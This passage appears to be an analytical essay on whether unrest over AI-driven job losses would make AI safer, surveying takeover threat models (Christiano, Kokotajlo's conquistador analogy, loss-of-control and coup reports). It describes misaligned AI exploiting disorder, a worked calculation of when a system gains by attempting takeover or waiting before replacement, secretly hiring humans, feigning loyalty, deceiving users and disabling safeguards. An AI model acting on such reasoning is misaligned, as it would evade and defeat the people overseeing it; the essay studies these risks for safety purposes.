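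AI that could replace a large share of office workers might also be able to do much of that research. If so, public support for a ban could peak just as the ban became hardest to enforce. A campaign that began with today's opposition to data centers would have less public anger behind it, but governments would have fewer and larger sites to inspect.

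## Whether a capable AI system could exploit disorder

Unrest could delay advanced AI and still leave people less safe, because it might give a misaligned system a better chance of taking power. If a developer has already built a very capable misaligned system, disorder would make it harder for people to notice what the system is doing, agree that it is dangerous and respond together.

This argument is a reason to doubt that unrest makes people safer, but not that it slows development. Riots could delay the next model by a year while weakening people's control over the models developers already have.

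Nobody knows whether there will be an AI system that tries to exploit disorder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a common reason to expect one, which is that power, resources and survival help with almost any aim. It also cites Rose Hadshar, a researcher who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI was a large threat to humanity's survival, and equally hard to be extremely confident that it was no threat. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that when current models act outside their instructions, they are usually pursuing the assigned task in the wrong way rather than following a hidden plan. But he does not rule out that more capable models will have such plans.

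### Why a failure might come during a crisis

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known account of how a crisis could help AI systems take power. Christiano worried that training could produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training would help them gain it. At first, these systems would be useful and look harmless. Companies, police forces and armies would automate more of their work, until people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. The systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they could gain more by securing influence after a catastrophe.

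Christiano thought an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably happen during "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. One reason is that people's ability to recover would decline gradually as they came to depend on automation, and a crisis would temporarily reduce it further. Recovery would therefore probably first become impossible during a crisis.

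Suppose a region needs 60 repair crews to restore electricity by hand if its automated controls fail. It has 100 crews in 2030 and loses ten a year to automation. Without unrest, it would first have too few crews in 2035. But if riots in 2032 kept 25 of the remaining 80 crews at home, only 55 could work, too few to restore power if the controls failed during the riots.

The crisis could also cause AI systems to fail. They learn from examples of how the world usually works, and may behave badly when conditions change. In Christiano's account, a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, which makes the disturbance larger. More systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too, while frightened people make further mistakes. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems that remain are too sophisticated for people to remove.

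Mass unemployment could make recovery easier or harder. Soon after their jobs were automated, many unemployed people would still know how to do them, so a government could call them back. But they might refuse to help an employer that had dismissed them, and after a decade many would have lost their skills. A government would be less vulnerable if it paid some of them to stay trained as a reserve.

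Christiano described how things might go wrong but didn't estimate the probability, and he warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. A country could also lose control without disorder. In another version of the story, police forces and armies become so automated that leaders one day give an order and nothing happens.

The story requires people to have deployed AI widely, which Christiano thought would be less likely if progress were very fast. In that case, the same problem could arise inside one AI laboratory. If research automation produces advanced AI while most people still have jobs, a riot might not affect the outcome unless it distracted the developer's staff or the officials who would have to respond.

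### Lessons from the conquistadors

History has few cases of a small group taking over a large society, and none involves AI. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three early sixteenth-century conquests that a small AI force could take over the world without overwhelmingly superior technology.

The conquest of the Inca empire is the historical case most relevant to unrest. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers, during a devastating plague and a civil war in which the emperor had just defeated his brother. Pizarro promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting and took him hostage, then used the emperor's authority to give orders to the Incas. After killing the emperor, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spanish put down rebellions for decades and had complete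 control by 1572.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, even though some opponents had more cannons.

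Kokotajlo concluded that a small force could conquer much larger ones if it had somewhat better technology and more skill in strategy and diplomacy. This suggests that an AI takeover might look like people with AI advisers defeating people without them, rather than a war between people and robots. The advisers might then end up as the real rulers. Unrest could help such a takeover by creating factions that wanted AI advice.

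Matthew Barnett, who also opposed an alliance with neo-Luddites, objected that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Smallpox had killed huge numbers of people in both American empires, and Barnett cited estimates of 60% to 90% for the Incas. Survivors were often disabled, busy nursing relatives or unable to tend crops. They also did not know what caused the disease and may have blamed one another, which would have made it harder to cooperate against the Spanish. Barnett also pointed out that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports, not whole civilisations.

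Kokotajlo replied that the Spanish had been so heavily outnumbered that disease could not account for their success. If a force with a small advantage could take over a region 10,000 times its size after disease had cut the region's strength by 90%, it could still take over a region 1,000 times its size without disease. Barnett thought a society that lost 90% of its people would also lose its chain of command and hardly be a society any longer. A reader suggested that this might mean losing more than 99.9% of its power. In that case, the force could take over a region no more than ten times its size without disease, which would be far less surprising.

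Kokotajlo responded by limiting the claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but thought this weakened it only slightly because civil wars and rebellions are common. Barnett answered that the revised claim was close to trivial, since it was no surprise that a well-organised group could take control of a society already in complete disarray. Barnett added that anyone worried about this should study what had caused the disarray. Kokotajlo later read three long books on the conquests and restored the original claim.

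### What the history supports

Kokotajlo proposed using the Black Death, which killed a large share of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, to test how important disease was in helping small groups of outsiders take over large regions. If such takeovers had happened often in the turmoil, that would be good evidence that disease was very important. Kokotajlo predicted that they mostly had not.

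That result would show that a plague is not enough to let a small group take over, but not that Pizarro could have succeeded without one. The Black Death also struck the armies that might have invaded, while many Spaniards had some immunity to smallpox. A better comparison would need an outside group with both immunity and better weapons, and there are few such cases.

The timing of the epidemics gives each side some support. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found his main allies, so disease cannot explain those successes, but it struck before the final assault. In Peru the disease came before Pizarro and may have helped cause the civil war he exploited.

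Historical evidence is clearest on the importance of local allies. *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, describes how Spanish commanders looked for rival peoples and used them against each other. When the Incas besieged Cuzco in 1536, they would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces if other Andeans had not fought for him. These allies grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000 after two of the Inca leader's brothers changed sides. In Yucatán, where the Spanish struggled to find reliable allies, they never controlled the whole peninsula.

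Political division is therefore a better reason to worry about unrest than property damage. Mass unemployment could create groups that hated each other enough to accept dangerous help, even though it would not kill half the population or leave people ignorant of the cause. A government might let an AI system run its police operations to defeat rebels, and the rebels might use another copy of the same system to plan attacks. However, most people angry about lost jobs would be hostile to AI, so an AI system could be a less attractive ally than Cortés was to the enemies of the Aztecs.

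The three conquests show that a small force can sometimes win, but not how often. Kokotajlo argued that he had not just selected lucky conquerors, because all three came from the same small region within a few decades. He had not heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing, and found him by looking for a third case that he expected to exist. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of cherry-picking. But the conquistadors could ride, fight and hold a hostage at swordpoint, while an AI system would need people or robots to do such things for it.

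### Electricity, chips and repairs

Disorder severe enough to leave people unable to resist an AI system could also stop the system from operating. A data center needs electricity and cooling, and its chips eventually fail. If order broke down over a large area, the system might lose power within days, and spare parts might not arrive. It could copy itself to a calmer country, but it would need enough suitable chips there.

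A misaligned system would therefore gain most from limited disorder, which distracts officials but leaves power stations and deliveries running. Limited disorder is also the most likely kind, since governments have usually kept control during mass unemployment.

A capable AI system might be able to pay people to do physical work. During mass unemployment, many people would be looking for work, and some might take a job without knowing that their employer was an AI system. But the system would need a lot of money, and it would have to keep the source of that money secret or hire people who didn't care where it came from. Capable robots would reduce the system's dependence on human workers, so disorder would become easier to exploit as robots spread.

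A system would also have to decide whether to act during the unrest or wait. Suppose it values complete control at 100 and continued cooperation at 30. If it tries to take control and fails, people shut it down, which it values at zero. It then gains by acting only if its chance of success is above 30%, so unrest that raised that chance from 20% to 40% would make an attempt worthwhile.

But if people will depend on the system so heavily in two years that its chance of success reaches 80%, it may do better to wait. Acting at once would be better only if people were more likely than not to discover or replace the system within those two years. Unrest is therefore most likely to trigger an attempt if a system has little time left, perhaps because its developer is about to train a successor. A very patient system might stay useful and harmless throughout the riots and gain more trust by helping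 to end them.

### Planning around unpredictable events

Disorder is hard to predict, which limits how well anyone can plan to use it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) explains that in some systems tiny uncertainties grow so quickly that no amount of intelligence can produce a reliable forecast. Such systems are chaotic in the mathematical sense, and even a peaceful system can be chaotic in this way. A pinball player cannot plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times first, and nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead.

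People's brains may be chaotic in this way too. If so, a system could not plan a takeover by simulating one person's exact reaction to a message, then the reactions of everyone that person met. A plan that depended on a riot in a particular city on a particular day would probably fail.

An AI system could exploit unrest without predicting it precisely. It could prepare for several kinds of crisis and respond to whichever came, just as a burglar who can't predict power cuts can still wait for one. AI Impacts notes that people can influence even the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, as long as they keep adjusting to what happens.

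Greater intelligence might be less of an advantage in disorderly conditions. In an earlier essay with Ben Edelman, Barak argued that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people helped by narrower AI could compete with a superintelligent system.

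AI Impacts considers that conclusion unlikely. Politicians and executives may succeed through other qualities, such as charm, and a smarter system could do better at the difficult task of finding good rules of thumb. The limits of prediction are therefore a good reason to doubt elaborate plots in which an AI system causes exactly the unrest it needs, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could exploit unrest that people had started.

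### Unrest before, during and after the arrival of a capable system

The danger depends heavily on when unrest happens. If it ends before any developer has a capable AI system, no such system can exploit it, although the unrest may already have weakened AI regulation.

| When unrest occurs | What a misaligned system could do | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before a capable system exists | Nothing | Depends mainly on how people use any delay |
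| While developers are building and testing one | Escape or gain access while staff and officials are distracted | Probably worse, unless development stops |
| After people have come to depend on one | Trigger or exploit failures across many services | Could be much worse |

In the layoffs-first timeline, unrest begins years before there is an advanced system to exploit it, so it has time to slow development. In the research-first timeline, advanced AI already exists when the unrest begins, so a misaligned system could exploit the disorder from the start. The argument about exploitation is therefore weakest where unrest is most likely to cause a delay.

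Both arguments apply at the same time if unrest continues until a capable system arrives, or if a system can cause serious harm before it meets the definition of advanced AI. This period could be long, because if unrest slowed development without stopping it, developers would spend longer working on dangerous systems in a disordered country.

Suppose that once a capable system exists, the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 2% in a calm year and 6% in a year of unrest. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much riots would raise the risk. Over two years, the total chance would be about 4% with calm and 12% with unrest. An earlier delay would make up for the difference only if it gave safety researchers enough time to reduce the risk by about eight percentage points.

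The nearest research concerns war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest three ways that civil wars and other smaller conflicts could make people lose control of AI:

- Urgent military needs could lead people to deploy systems before they are safe.
- A struggling state could use AI to replace missing officials and officers, which would give a misaligned system more information and power.
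- People could find it harder to see that a system was misbehaving, work out which system was responsible and intervene.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and do not estimate the size of the effect. They also give reasons it could be smaller. Armed forces want reliable systems, AI could help people monitor a conflict, and a state that used AI to assist officials could keep people in charge. Fighters would also need access to highly capable systems. Riots over jobs would usually create less urgency than a civil war, so the research is only weak evidence about ordinary unrest. The second danger seems the most likely to apply to such unrest, because a government short of police and clerks would be tempted to let AI do their work.

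The harm a system could do would depend on the access people had given it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. It says society is likely to reach this state as companies and governments use AI in more important roles. Misalignment or a malfunction in the system would trigger the loss of control, so unrest alone could not cause it.

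Stix and colleagues think people could live with the vulnerability if they kept limiting what AI systems may do, monitored them and had emergency plans ready. But unrest could remove these safeguards, because each requires people who turn up to work and have the authority to act. A government that expected unrest could reduce the danger by giving its AI systems no more access than each task needed, and by refusing to extend that access in an emergency.

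### When disorder does the harm

AI could contribute to a catastrophe during unrest without trying to take power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Governments have introduced a basic income, but political limits and corporate resistance to taxes have kept it too low. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and one another. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and AI systems in hospitals and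 communications start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this scenario, unemployment makes society fragile, but the riots start after the blackouts. Unemployment is more plausible as a contributor to collapse than as its only cause, since countries survived high unemployment in the 1930s. The blackouts would also stop or greatly delay AI development, because developers could hardly train models without electricity. This scenario is the clearest case in which disorder might prevent advanced AI but still leave almost everyone worse off.

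One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can spread around the world, but governments and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it does not show how likely its many failures are to occur together.

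In early 2025 a researcher at Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published *The Loss of Control Playbook*, described a messier route to catastrophe. In this scenario, developers can control AI well enough to make human-level systems very useful, but don't know how to control superintelligence. Progress from human-level systems to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three developers are within six months of each other, so all are afraid to slow down. Systems sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off safeguards, but nobody considers any single incident serious enough to stop development.

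Most people in this scenario dislike AI because it takes away their jobs and sense of purpose, but they have no movement strong enough to change the course of AI development. The political pressure that exists mostly concerns jobs rather than catastrophic risks. Companies, governments and armies each blame the others for the race. Eventually a series of events leads to disaster, with no single cause. The researcher considered this the typical form a catastrophe would take, but not the most likely outcome.

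A reader replied that people should set up emergency response teams before such a period began. The reader had nearly founded one, but the cryptocurrency exchange FTX never paid a promised grant, and other funders declined to provide $200,000 to $500,000. A standing team could help during unrest because its members would already know whom to call and what to switch off, but it would still need a government able to act on its advice.

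Barak describes a similar "hot mess" in which people blame AI, rightly or wrongly, for large job losses, and their anger slows the construction of data centers. Companies then reserve their scarce compute for the customers who pay most. After terrorists use AI in a serious attack, the US government panics and keeps all new models from the public. Developers use the best models only for their own research and for national security. China begins a secret programme to catch up. One side then believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

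The early part of this scenario resembles the opposition to data centers in 2026, although that opposition has mostly concerned bills, water and land. Each later step depends on choices that governments could make differently. Barak is optimistic overall, but thinks that if AI turns out badly, it will most likely be through a combination of problems. The scenario also shows how a backlash could slow the public use of AI more than the research. A shortage of compute delays some work, but the remaining compute goes to secret military projects and AI research, where outsiders are less able to notice mistakes.

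Barak suggests spreading the economic benefits of AI widely to make this outcome less likely. That advice conflicts with Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to let workers suffer until they demand a ban. If Barak is right, withholding support would raise the risk of disorder that could make AI more dangerous, and it might not lead to a ban.

### People who use AI to take power

A capable AI system that obeys its owners could also be dangerous during unrest. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people with sole control of an aligned system more powerful than the rest of humanity could take over whenever they chose. They could do this secretly or by manipulating the public into welcoming them as leaders.

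A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Barak worries about AI systems that would not leak, resign or report wrongdoing if a government told them to target its opponents. A leader who replaced enough staff with such systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

A government might use riots as an excuse to take emergency powers, postpone an election and put AI in charge of surveillance. Frightened voters might accept this, at least at first. Jobless people would also have less power to resist through strikes, because the government and its supporters would no longer depend on their labour. The Nazis, by contrast, needed millions of people to run the state, even though it was already working when they took it over.

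This danger could remain even if researchers made AI safe, meaning that it did what its makers intended. Unrest might give them time to solve that problem, but the extra time would not determine who gave the system its instructions. A coup during unrest could also end the delay that the unrest had caused, because the new rulers would have strong reasons to protect AI development.

An AI-enabled coup could end with a misaligned system in power. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal of authority, and could not easily use other people to control it. Plotters who had pushed aside the army and civil service would have removed many of the people able to stop the AI. If the system had only pretended to be loyal, it could keep the power it had seized for them.

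The same reader finds a successful coup encouraging in one respect, because AI systems that could take over a country but handed control to the people who had asked for it were probably doing what their owners wanted. That would be little comfort to everyone else in the country, and the plotters would not learn whether the AI was loyal until they had given it the chance to betray them.
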